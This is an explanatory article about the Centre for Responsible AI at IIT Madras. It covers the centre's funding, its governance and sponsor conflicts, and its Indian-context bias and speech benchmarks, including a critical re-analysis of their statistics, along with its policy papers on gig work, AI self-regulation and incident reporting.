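# The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras and responsible AI research in Chennai

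## What the centre is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) is a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public university in Chennai, southern India. It opened in April 2023 with US$1 million from Google. Its researchers test language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for bias and other faults in Indian settings, and write policy papers on how India should govern AI. They also advise the Indian government, chiefly through the centre's head, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran. Responsible AI is work to make AI systems fair, explainable, safe and accountable to the people they affect.

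The centre released several of its best-known products on one day, at a conclave on AI governance in October 2025. According to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*, they included IndiCASA, a dataset for detecting stereotypes about Indian social groups; a tool that tests chatbots automatically; a proposed national scheme for reporting AI incidents; and a study of gig workers managed partly by algorithms. Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) covered a white paper on AI and Indian jobs that followed in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026) reported on a further paper the month after.

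When the centre works with the government, it is usually with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads national AI policy, or the IndiaAI Mission, the MeitY programme that funds and coordinates national AI work. The centre and the Mission jointly held a conclave on AI safety in Chennai in December 2025, which the Press Information Bureau announced in *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). The conclave was held in preparation for the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi two months later. DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* reported that the centre was one of the summit's "knowledge partners".

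### Founding

Google announced its grant for the centre in 2022, before the centre existed, according to Analytics India Magazine's *IIT Madras Launches Centre for Responsible AI, Promotes Ethical AI Practices*. The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, an existing group at the university, launched the new centre, according to the government portal IndiaAI. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state at MeitY and at the skills ministry, inaugurated it on 27 April 2023.

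The first workshop, "Responsible AI for India", took place on 15 May 2023. Abhishek Singh, then chief executive of the government's Digital India Corporation, said the day's discussions would help "evolve our framework, our guidelines and our policies" for responsible AI. The centre had not yet produced any research of its own. In a press release the same day, IIT Madras (2023) promised journal articles, white papers, patents, datasets and software, as well as sector-specific recommendations for policymakers and training for people who build or use AI.

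The release also named six early collaborators. Three represent business: NASSCOM (the Indian software industry's trade association), SICCI (a chamber of commerce) and TiE (an entrepreneurs' network). The others were the legal think tank Vidhi, the hospital CMC Vellore, and RIS, a think tank of the foreign ministry. NASSCOM was preparing course material and toolkits with the centre, and Vidhi was collaborating on ways to give affected people a say in AI projects. The centre's research began with three themes: understandable AI, safe AI, and AI and society. Early projects included explainable AI in financial technology and the assessment of endoscopies.

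The centre is "formally a member" of the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI), according to CeRAI's *IIT-Madras receives ₹110-crore endowment to establish Wadhwani School of Data Science*. IIT Madras (2024) announced the school on 30 January 2024, with a gift of 110 crore rupees (1.1 billion rupees, or about US$13 million) from Sunil Wadhwani, a former student who co-founded the IT companies IGATE and Mastech Digital. The school runs degree programmes and aims to advise government on AI policy. Wadhwani's gift was about thirteen times the size of Google's, but it went to the whole school, and IIT Madras did not announce what share, if any, the centre would receive.

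### People

The centre describes itself as a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre". In universities, "virtual" commonly means that a centre has no department of its own, and that its professors keep their posts elsewhere and come together for its projects. The 2024 staff list fits that description, with Ravindran and three assistant professors from the computer science department, and one professor from humanities and social sciences, who makes the group interdisciplinary. "Virtual" has little to do with working online here, since most of the entries in CeRAI's *Events* have a venue on the Chennai campus.

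Besides these five, CeRAI listed eleven other people in 2024: a postdoctoral researcher, a research scientist, two research advisors, a doctoral student, two post-baccalaureate fellows (recent graduates doing research before further study) and four people in management and support. Nine outside associates held fellowships that year, including lawyers, the co-founder of the civic technology group Tattle, the head of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, and the chief scientist of the American company Fiddler AI. The list in CeRAI's *Associate-Fellows* has since grown to thirteen.

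Junior staff do much of the work. Santhosh G S, a post-baccalaureate fellow, and Akshay Govind, an undergraduate, were the first two authors on IndiCASA. Their co-authors were a senior research scientist at the centre, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, and Ravindran. Omir Kumar, a policy analyst, co-wrote the gig-work study and a chatbot that explains policy documents. The centre also teaches, and its March 2024 newsletter, CeRAI's *Roundup* (2024), advertised a summer school, a two-week executive certificate and a two-month course for managers.

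The chief executive, Hemant Pande, manages the centre day to day. He previously ran the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and significantly increased industry partnerships and funding there, according to his CeRAI profile, *Hemant Pande*.

Ravindran is the founding head of WSAI, the Robert Bosch Centre and CeRAI, according to his biography at HCSS, a Dutch think tank on strategic affairs. He also heads the university's Department of Data Science and AI and holds several government advisory roles. For more than three decades he has researched reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Because he heads both WSAI and CeRAI, he reports to himself within the school. Effective oversight of the centre therefore has to come from the university's director or the governing council, and the council's membership matters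 more than it would if the centre's head reported to someone else in the school.

### Neighbouring groups in Chennai

The Robert Bosch Centre, set up in August 2017, does general research in data science and AI and has its own consortium of paying companies. AI4Bharat, also part of the Wadhwani school, builds technology for Indian languages. It was the partner on four models for speech, translation and text recognition that IIT Madras released in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). itihaasa Research and Digital studies how new technologies develop in India. Its co-founder Krishnan Narayanan is also a CeRAI researcher and co-wrote the gig-work study.

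These groups divide their work only loosely. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for evaluating AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform also covers safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, which is close to CeRAI's own work. The Wadhwani school and itihaasa also jointly run a discussion network on how people and AI might work together. Its fellows are mostly academics but include the chess champion Viswanathan Anand.

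### The companies that pay

Companies support the centre by joining its consortium at different tiers. Google was the first platinum member. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, joined at the same tier on 25 September 2023 for five years. Ericsson (2023) announced that its research arm "will support and participate in all research activities" at the centre, which is broad wording for a sponsor because it covers policy work as well as engineering. Ericsson said it joined because AI algorithms would run future 6G networks.

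Researchers presented four projects at the signing, and only one, on getting competing control systems in a network to cooperate, was clearly related to Ericsson's telecoms business. The other three dealt with bias in medical language models, public participation in AI projects (borrowing from town planning and forest rights), and when a model's internal "attention" patterns explain its output.

Roche Diagnostics, the Swiss maker of medical tests, joined as a gold member in February 2025. The partnership covers joint research on AI for in-vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) and began with a symposium on responsible AI in healthcare on 10 February. IIT Madras (2025) did not say how much Roche contributed, and Ericsson did not say how much it gave. Google's is the only corporate contribution with a stated amount in these announcements.

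CeRAI's *Collaborators* also mentions Intel, GE, IBM Research and Microsoft Research alongside Google. This is weak evidence that they are members, because the text describes partnerships built "over the years" in data science and AI generally, and seems to have been carried over from the older Robert Bosch Centre.

It is also unclear what a company gets in return. CeRAI's partner pages for Ericsson and Roche give each company's tier but no price or list of benefits. The nearest guide is the price list of the Robert Bosch Centre (RBCDSAI), where platinum membership costs 25 lakh rupees a year (2.5 million rupees, about US$30,000) plus tax. Membership buys a named faculty contact, free entry to four kinds of event, two half-day workshops a year on topics that members vote for, contact with final-year students, a plaque, and early access to publications, reports and datasets. CeRAI's terms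 may be quite different. Google's US$1 million would pay for more than thirty years of platinum membership at the Bosch centre, so it was clearly more than a subscription.

If CeRAI offered early access, it would be the most sensitive of these benefits, because a company that makes language models could see an unflattering test of its own product before the public did.

### Independence

Two of the centre's funders, Google and Ericsson, also help to govern it. In 2024 the centre listed Manish Gupta, the Director of Google Research India, as a member of its governing body, which the IIT Madras director chaired. By November 2025 Kaushik Dey, who heads AI research at Ericsson's laboratory in India, had joined him on the eight-member Governing Council. The other members included Ravindran, Pande, IIT Madras director V. Kamakoti and the university's dean for industrial consultancy and sponsored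 research.

Gupta and Dey both appear to have kept their seats. CeRAI's *Manish Gupta* still listed him as a member in December 2025, and WSAI's *Kaushik Dey* listed Dey's council seat as current in July 2026. The job title on Gupta's CeRAI profile is probably out of date. Ashoka University's *Manish Gupta* describes him as a senior director at Google DeepMind, in charge of AI research teams in India and Japan. The change makes the potential conflict more direct, because Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which are an obvious subject for the kind of tests CeRAI runs.

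The worry applies even if everyone behaves well, because CeRAI evaluates language models and Google sells them. CeRAI also recommends rules for AI that both companies would have to follow. Its founding aim was to become "the standard body in the country" for recommending AI guidelines, and according to WSAI's *Centre for Responsible AI*, it is "fast becoming" that. The phrase expresses a hope of influence and carries no legal authority, since India's national standards body in law is the Bureau of Indian Standards. But because CeRAI wants the whole country to follow its guidelines, it has more reason than most centres to show that its sponsors do not shape them.

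Some facts suggest that the companies' influence is limited. Their employees hold two of the eight seats, a public university's director chaired the body in 2024, and the Wadhwani gift gives the wider school a large source of money that comes from neither company. Google has already paid its founding grant, so it has less leverage than a sponsor that pays each year. However, a centre of this size will want further grants, and Ravindran has held a visiting position at Google Research. Such positions are common among senior computer scientists and prove nothing about his judgement, but his makes the relationship closer than a donation alone would suggest.

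The centre's pages on its council, its members and its partners contain no conflict-of-interest policy and no reply to this concern. An outsider cannot tell from them what the council decides, including whether it approves individual projects or only meets once a year to hear a report. The pages also don't show whether Gupta and Dey step aside when the council discusses their employers, or whether sponsors see results early.

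Sponsors would probably find it easier to influence which questions the centre studies than what answers it reaches. A researcher who hopes for renewed funding may, without being asked, choose a safer topic over a test that could produce a bad result for Gemini. The risk also depends on the kind of work. When the centre's researchers publish a dataset and a method, as they did with IndiCASA, anyone with access to the models can rerun the test and catch a skewed result. A recommendation that companies should regulate themselves can't be tested this way, so readers have to judge it by its arguments, knowing who paid for the work.

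## Tests of language models in Indian settings

CeRAI's best-known test of language models, IndiCASA, tests for stereotypes. Two others cover how models explain medical answers and which universities they recommend to students. The code for all three is public, and the studies used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### IndiCASA

Most tests for bias in language models come from the United States or Europe. One widely used American test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the social group they mention, and it measures which sentence in each pair a model gives a higher probability. It covers race but not caste, India's hereditary system of social rank. A model could therefore do well on it and still produce caste stereotypes.

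*IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adapted the American test for India. It dropped the pairs on race, religion, nationality and sexual orientation, which fitted India poorly, and kept 542 others after editing. It added 258 new pairs on religion and caste, written with help from language models.

A list of caste names is not enough to catch these stereotypes, because whether a name fits a stereotype depends on the rest of the sentence. *IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Govind and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Brahmins and Kshatriyas, two upper castes. A sentence about living in a mansion fits the stereotypes of both groups, but one about eating only vegetarian food fits Brahmins much better.

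To build the dataset, the CeRAI team took sentence pairs from IndiBias and had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write 40 variations on each pair. Half were stereotypes and half were "anti-stereotypes", which reverse the usual association, such as a Dalit family (Dalits are the lowest-ranked group) living in a luxurious mansion. Language experts deleted duplicates and corrected grammar. Social scientists then removed sentences that expressed no clear stereotype or anti-stereotype and checked the rest for cultural accuracy. That left 2,575 sentences: 853 on gender, 504 on socioeconomic status, 498 on caste, 422 on religion and 298 on disability.

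The team used these sentences to train an encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Ordinary encoders produce almost the same numbers for "the Dalit family lived in a mansion" and "the Brahmin family lived in a mansion", because only one word differs. Training moved stereotypes closer to each other and further from anti-stereotypes. Before training, the chosen encoder rated two sentences of the same kind only 0.016 more similar than two of opposite kinds, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. After training, the gap was 0.445.

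The test is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The researchers hid the word for the social group in IndiBias sentences and prompted each model to fill the gap with a word about caste, gender or whichever category applied. They then used the encoder to compare each completed sentence with a known stereotype and a known anti-stereotype, and labelled it as whichever was closer. Each model completed every item five times, and the researchers used the majority label.

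The share of completions labelled as stereotypes is the stereotype probability, *p*. The Bias Score measures how far this is from an even split:

Bias Score = 100 × (|*p* − 0.5| + |(1 − *p*) − 0.5|) = 200 × |*p* − 0.5|

If three quarters of a model's completions are stereotypes, *p* is 0.75. The share of stereotypes is then 0.25 above an even split, and the share of anti-stereotypes is 0.25 below it. These differences add up to 0.5, which gives a score of 50. The score measures distance from an even split in either direction, so a model that produced stereotypes a quarter of the time would also score 50.

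The researchers tested seven models with between about one billion and nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are their Bias Scores, rounded:

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
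| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

Santhosh and colleagues concluded that every model showed some bias, that disability bias was the most persistent, and that religious bias was generally low. They suggested that developers worldwide had already worked harder on religious bias.

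### How reliable the IndiCASA scores are

The paper's text and results table give different disability scores for the same models. Llama-3.1-8B scores 34.047 in the text but 25.000 in the table, Gemma-2-9B scores 31.746 and 16.666, and Phi-3.5-mini scores 35.079 and 50.000. The table is probably right, because it matches the values in the appendix, which reports the same results on a second measure of bias. The text may describe an earlier run. If so, scores can change by 15 points between runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that repeated runs differ only slightly.

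The disability scores also seem to come from only about 24 items. Six of the seven disability probabilities are multiples of 1/24 (Phi's 0.750 is 18 out of 24, for example), and the seventh fits 14 out of 22. IndiBias has only about 30 disability pairs, which is consistent with this inference.

With 24 items, the standard error of the Bias Score is about 20 points. A neutral model would score about 16 on average by chance, because the score counts a lean in either direction. Gemma-2-9B's 16.7 is therefore no evidence of bias. Phi's 50 is stronger evidence, since a neutral model would score that high only about 2% of the time. All seven models also leaned towards the stereotype, which is better evidence than most of the individual scores. But they were all tested on the same 24 items, so a few odd ones could have skewed every result.

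Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B show a gender bias that is larger and much better supported than the disability bias the paper emphasises. The same arithmetic suggests about 197 gender items and a standard error of about 7 points, so the models' scores of 37.1 and 32.7, respectively, are far larger than chance would produce.

The small disability set also distorts the overall ranking, because the overall score is a simple average of the five categories. About 24 disability items count as much as 197 gender items. Without the disability category, Gemma-2-9B would have the highest average, at 22.8, instead of Mistral and Phi.

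The results are also incomplete, because the researchers left out items when a model failed to follow the required format after five retries. They note that this happened more often with smaller models such as Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2-1B, and that Gemma models often refused prompts about caste or religion during internal experiments. The fractions in the table suggest that Gemma-3-1B, the model with the lowest overall bias score, had scores for only about 149 of the 197 gender items and 87 of the 108 socioeconomic ones. Its low score may be genuine, but the missing answers could have changed it.

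The encoder also makes mistakes. A classifier built on it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.84 overall, but only about 0.75 on disability and religion. If a quarter of labels were wrong, equally often in both directions, the measured Bias Score would be about half the true one, so the low religion scores may partly reflect a weak encoder. The majority vote, by contrast, can inflate the score. If a model chose the stereotype 60% of the time on every item, the stereotype would win the vote on 68% of items, raising the model's score from 20 to about 37.

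The even split is a debatable ideal. Santhosh and colleagues argue that a fair model should prefer neither stereotypes nor their opposites, as earlier bias tests also assumed. That makes sense for a sentence about someone's honesty or cleverness, but less for one about poverty, where groups differ in real life and a model might be reflecting the facts. The encoder also has no "neutral" label, so it must label every completion as either a stereotype or its opposite. A model that picked caste names at random might not score zero either, because more names may fit the stereotype than its opposite.

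The study included none of the large commercial models that most people use. The method needs only a model's written answers, so the researchers could also have tested Gemini or GPT models. All three CeRAI studies included Google's smaller Gemma models, and some of the results were unflattering. This is modest evidence that Google's funding has not kept its products out of the centre's tests, although Gemma matters much less to Google's business than Gemini does.

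### LExT and explanations of medical answers

In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for how far people can trust a model's explanations, which can be misleading even when its answers are correct. The score combines plausibility (whether an explanation is sensible and stable) with faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer). They tried it on medical questions.

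Plausibility covers correctness and consistency. Correctness measures how closely the explanation matches an expert's, with a lower mark if the medical terms don't match. Consistency measures how much that match varies when the same question is asked five times and then in three paraphrased versions.

Faithfulness has three parts:

- A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model says whether the explanation can answer them.
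- The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The tested model gains a point if it changes its answer accordingly and loses one if it doesn't.
- The tested model names five keywords that matter to its answer. The researchers remove them, first all together and then one by one, and give credit when the model admits that it no longer has enough information.

The final score is the harmonic mean of plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*):

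LExT = 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*)

A model's LExT score is pulled down if it does well on only one of plausibility and faithfulness. On one dataset, Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility but 0.23 for faithfulness. Its LExT score was 0.36, while an ordinary average of the two would be 0.51.

Shailya and colleagues tested three general models and three trained further on medical text. On QPain, a set of cases about treating pain, Llama 3 scored highest at 0.66, followed by the medical model MMed-Llama3 at 0.45. The other four scored between 0.30 and 0.36. On PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, Gemma scored highest at 0.69, followed by Llama 3 at 0.53 and MMed-Llama3 at 0.52. The researchers concluded that Llama 3 and Gemma beat the medical models, but Gemma scored well below MMed-Llama3 on QPain.

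In eleven of the twelve published results, the faithfulness score equals the average of the second and third parts alone, so the researchers seem to have left out the question-answering part, which their method includes. With all three parts included, MMed-Llama3, a medical model, would take second place on PubMedQA with a score of about 0.55, ahead of Llama 3 at about 0.52. This weakens the claim that general models do better.

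The consistency measure is also too easy to score well on. It equals one minus the variance, which is always small for numbers between 0 and 1. A model whose match with the expert fell from 0.87 to 0.32 on one of five attempts would still get about 0.95. Every model in the study scored at least 0.96, so this measure, which makes up half of the plausibility score, barely distinguishes them. A model can also do well on the keyword test by often answering "Unknown". Meditron, a medical model, got 0.59 this way on QPain despite poor results elsewhere.

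### University recommendations

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B to recommend master's programmes. All four authors work at CeRAI. They invented 360 student profiles by combining three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities, and analysed more than 25,000 recommendations. Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were in the United States or Britain. The average prestige score of Mistral's suggestions was 41% lower for "low-class" students than for "high-class" ones. Women and transgender students got more suggestions in social policy even when their profiles included an engineering background. The authors also wrote that India was "completely invisible", since all three models scored zero for it. That slightly overstates the result, because Llama did name one of about 46 Indian universities in the catalogue,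 but it ranked so low that the formula produced a zero. The prestige finding also needs some care, because the prompt asked for places where the student had a good chance of acceptance, and a student with little money may well want a cheaper university.

### Tools for testing chatbots and reading policy

The AI Evaluation Tool sends test prompts to a chatbot through WhatsApp, a website or an app, as a user would, and checks the replies for things like grammar and toxic language, according to slides by Ravindran. Version 0.2.0, which CeRAI released in October 2025, had 41 evaluation strategies, 48 metrics and more than 400 test cases. PolicyBot, the centre's open-source chatbot, is meant to explain policy documents to people without specialist knowledge.

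### Voice of India

AI4Bharat, which is also at IIT Madras, has tested far more widely used systems with Josh Talks. The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026) reported the first results from their Voice of India platform in February, before the two launched it in August 2026. The published results are for speech recognition. According to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks*, AI4Bharat is also developing tests of language models' safety and abilities in Indian settings, which as of July 2026 were due "soon".

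*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) described the speech test in April. The test uses 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation from 36,691 people in 15 languages, with more recordings from more populous regions. The main measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a system adds enough extra words. Many Indian words have several valid spellings, so the test accepts any of them.

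In April, none of the 14 systems had an error rate below 20%, the level Bhogale and colleagues associate with practical use, in every language. The best system overall, from the Indian company Sarvam, had error rates from 5.0% in Hindi to 24.8% in Maithili. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 295.9% in Gujarati.

By August the results looked better. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026), a report marked as a draft, found that ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, Sarvam's Saaras v3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all had error rates below 20% in 14 languages. Part of the improvement probably came from changes to the test. The report left out Maithili, where Gemini 3 Pro had failed in April. Error rates also fell for systems whose names had not changed. In Telugu, AI4Bharat's own IndicConformer went from 23.7% to 20.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 21.9% to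 18.3%.

Rediff reported the launch of an "independent" platform, but AI4Bharat helps build some of the systems it ranks. AI4Bharat helped release models including Indic-Transcribe in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026). A system called Indic Transcribe Core had a 3.5% error rate in Hindi in Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026), slightly lower than the 3.8% for Saaras v3 in the ElevenLabs report.

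IndicConformer generated the first drafts of the reference transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, which native speakers then corrected. In April it ranked first or second in these four languages and fourth or lower in all the others. The reviewers may have left some of its wording in place, which would make its output look more accurate. But AI4Bharat's model may also be better than its rivals at these less widely supported languages, and six rounds of checking should have removed many errors. A new set of transcripts written from scratch would show whether the drafts gave it an advantage.

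Compared with IndiCASA, Voice of India has much more data and tests current commercial products. It is harder for outsiders to check because most of the test set is private, but publishing the whole set would let developers train their systems on the answers.

### What the tests can show about deployed systems

Controlled tests are a good way to find causes. In the university study, the researchers could change a student's gender and keep everything else the same, so a consistent difference in the advice must come from gender. A school or company could use such a test to rule out a model with an obvious problem.

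The tests can't show how often real users encounter that problem. A company that deploys a chatbot usually adds its own instructions, search results and safety filters, and people rarely ask it to fill in a blank with a caste name. A filter might catch a stereotype that the model produces on its own, while a long conversation might lead to one that a single-sentence test misses. CeRAI's AI Evaluation Tool is more promising here because it can test the finished chatbot through the same app that people use.

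IndiCASA's sentences are in English, but many Indians use chatbots in other languages, and Sahoo and colleagues found that a model's bias can change with the language. They measured how often a model preferred the more stereotypical of two sentences, with 50% as neutral. On caste, the model XLM-R leaned against the stereotypes in English (34%) and slightly towards them in Hindi (55%).

Voice of India comes closest to ordinary use because it tests commercial products on real phone conversations. But its makers removed the recordings with the poorest sound, so errors on bad lines may be more common than the results suggest. Error rates also vary widely with where a speaker lives. Bhogale and colleagues found average error rates across four systems of about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, and 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south.

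## Interviews, consultations and policy proposals

CeRAI's papers on self-regulation and incident reporting rely on anonymous interviews with experts and on existing research. Readers can't repeat these interviews, so it matters who the researchers spoke to. A separate paper on gig work proposes how India should treat workers managed by algorithms, and another on "frugal" AI proposes what kind of models the country should build.

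### Gig workers and their apps

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (October 2025), by Omir Kumar and Krishnan Narayanan, is about how apps and human supervisors together manage gig workers. Kumar previously worked at Zomato, a food delivery company. In *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work*, The Tribune quoted him as saying that "not enough attention has been paid to the technology" behind gig work. Projections suggest that gig work will employ more than 23.5 million blue-collar workers in India by 2029–30.

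In algorithmic management, software makes decisions that a supervisor would otherwise make, such as who gets which job. IT for Change's *There's no ghost in the machine* describes one common system, in which platforms sort workers into tiers by performance and give the higher tiers priority for time slots. A worker can lose good hours this way without any manager deciding it.

Kumar and Narayanan found that workers lacked clear information about their pay and had poor ways to resolve complaints, according to Asianet Newsable's *IIT Madras report unpacks AI's role in managing India's gig workers*. They also found advantages, including greater efficiency and easier access to work. They recommended a "pragmatic middle path" between innovation and digital safeguards for workers, according to DT Next's *Voices for inclusive governance framework booms at IIT-M's AI conclave*. Their most concrete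 proposal is a Unified Worker Interface, a shared public digital system that would give workers portable benefits, according to NewKerala's *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work*. Portable benefits alone would not solve the two problems they found, because workers would still need platforms to explain why their pay had fallen and to have someone handle their complaints.

DT Next's account of the launch doesn't include the number of workers in the study or how the researchers chose them, so the findings show that the problems exist but not how common they are. Larger studies are possible. IT for Change cites a 2024 survey by the research group Paigam of 10,000 ride-hailing and food delivery workers in eight cities. India Development Review's *What the data reveals about India's gig workers* describes a phone study of 2,547 active drivers and 114 inactive ones. That study reached about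 18% of the suitable active drivers but only 11% of the inactive ones, a gap that matters because inactive drivers may have had the most to complain about.

### Self-regulation

Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer and associate research fellow at the centre, wrote *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025). He used to lead public policy for Google in India, and he discloses in the paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings. According to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*, the centre launched the paper on 15 April with remarks from Ravindran and Abhishek Singh, by then an additional secretary at MeitY. A roundtable on voluntary commitments followed.

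Mohanty defines self-regulation as rules that companies are free to adopt and courts can't enforce. Breaking them brings no civil or criminal penalty, though an industry body might expel a member. The rules should also be flexible, and government and civil society should have a say in them. They can be a company's own principles, joint commitments such as those the White House secured from AI companies in 2023, or voluntary technical standards.

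Mohanty drew on published work and interviews with "more than a dozen" experts, though his notes number the interviews only up to 12. The interviewees include three executives at global technology companies, two at industry associations and two senior government officials, and most of the others work in law or policy consulting. He identifies none as working for a civil-society organisation. For civil-society views he relied mostly on published articles and submissions, some from outside India. The interviews are a reasonable guide to what large companies and officials want, but they are too few and too one-sided to support his claim of "broad consensus" on how India should govern AI.

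The government supports self-regulation because it wants AI to drive economic growth. People in industry also support it, and many accept that high-risk uses may need extra rules. Civil-society groups doubt that companies will change harmful behaviour when nobody can hold them to account, and they want binding rules alongside the voluntary ones.

Officials and executives also disagreed about what companies should promise. Officials wanted companies to adapt global principles to India, for example by dealing with bias about caste, religion and language. Executives replied that this requires local knowledge and changes to product plans, and complained of "commitment fatigue" from satisfying so many countries. Most agreed that voluntary rules should cover harmful outputs, but they were divided on training data. Some executives feared that disclosing it would expose trade secrets, and one lawyer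 preferred to change copyright law.

Mohanty's first recommendation is to classify AI uses by risk, using data, case studies and incident reports from India. He expects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to need binding rules, but considered the risks of superintelligence too unclear to justify regulation yet. He also recommends that the government:

- help to start, draft and endorse voluntary codes, and settle disputes between companies;
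- reward companies that sign up, for example with public contracts, IndiaAI Mission grants or access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision;
- encourage transparency reports, audits and hearings in place of legal enforcement;
- support the system through an AI Safety Institute and a council of technical advisers.

These rewards would make self-regulation more effective but less voluntary. A company that depends on government contracts can hardly refuse a commitment it needs to bid. Mohanty also reports a "tacit understanding" that the government will introduce binding rules if the voluntary ones fail, so companies would sign up under some threat of law.

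### The incident reporting framework

Six months later, the centre published a more demanding proposal. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) argues for a national body to collect reports of harm from AI and follow each one until someone deals with it.

Raju and Ravindran interviewed experts "from diverse backgrounds" but don't say how many or where they worked. They also compared seven existing databases, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. None requires AI companies to report, and each collects information differently, which makes the results hard to combine. Some have forms that only a technical expert could fill in. Readers can check this comparison, and it is a good argument for trying something new. But Raju and Ravindran didn't pilot their own scheme, so the paper doesn't show that it would work.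 They recommend starting with pilots in a sector such as healthcare, finance or education.

They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. They list harm to health, finances, reputation, mental wellbeing, critical infrastructure, national security, constitutional rights and the environment. A further category, "AI-enabled harms", includes malfunctions, deepfakes and "unforeseen behaviour". This category makes the definition very broad because it counts a malfunction as a harm in itself. Taken literally, the definition would include a chatbot's wrong answer even if nobody believed it.

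Raju and Ravindran prefer that an independent ombudsman run the scheme, because India has no AI equivalent of CERT-In, the government team that handles cybersecurity incidents. But they also propose placing the board that manages incidents under the IndiaAI Mission. That would weaken the board's independence, since the Mission promotes AI and the board would have to investigate the government's own systems. A part-time advisory committee would oversee the work and might have the power to shut down critical services.

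The database would be federated, which means that regional and sectoral bodies would keep their own records and the national database could search and combine them. Software would collect incidents from news articles, court filings and other databases. People would report through four channels:

- **Closed community:** the incident team would file cases that it found itself or heard about from whistleblowers and developers.
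- **Mandatory:** developers, deployers and providers of high-risk systems would have to report incidents.
- **Voluntary:** companies with lower-risk systems could report, as could individuals.
- **Citizen:** members of the public, journalists and civil-society groups could report what they had experienced or seen.

Experts told Raju and Ravindran that the database should at first only collect incidents, but that it could later monitor how companies responded and eventually act as a regulator.

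The ombudsman would also keep a registry called Public Sector AI Watch, listing the AI systems the government uses to serve the public and their known limitations. People harmed by an AI system could complain to the organisation that runs it and then, if that failed, to a national body. Regulators could fine those responsible or take a system out of service.

### How one case would go through the framework

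Suppose a state welfare department uses an AI system to find people who no longer qualify for a pension. The system wrongly matches a widow with a wealthier woman of the same name, and the department stops the widow's payments.

The incident team's first task is to identify the incident. The widow knows only that her money hasn't arrived, and Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that people often don't realise AI is involved. A neighbour or local charity could check the registry and learn that the department uses AI to decide who qualifies. Otherwise, the team's software might find a newspaper story about missing pensions.

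She could then report the incident on a website or through WhatsApp, in a regional language and anonymously if she wished. For people like her, Raju and Ravindran also recommend a free phone line and local helpers. The department would have to file its own report if its system counted as high-risk. It probably would, since Raju and Ravindran list welfare systems among the high-impact uses the registry should cover, but they note that India has no official risk classification.

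At the assessment stage, an analyst would check the report and rate its severity and impact. The widow wouldn't need to supply proof, but the analyst might need the department's records to find out why the system rejected her. Raju and Ravindran saw a similar problem when they tested a chatbot with harmful prompts. The model hid the harmful text behind a policy warning, so an outsider would need the operator's logs to verify what had happened.

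Severity depends partly on how many people an incident affects, so a single lost pension could rank low. The reporting form would flag similar incidents to prevent duplicates. The team would have to count these reports before merging them, because a thousand similar complaints would be the best evidence that the department had cut off a thousand people.

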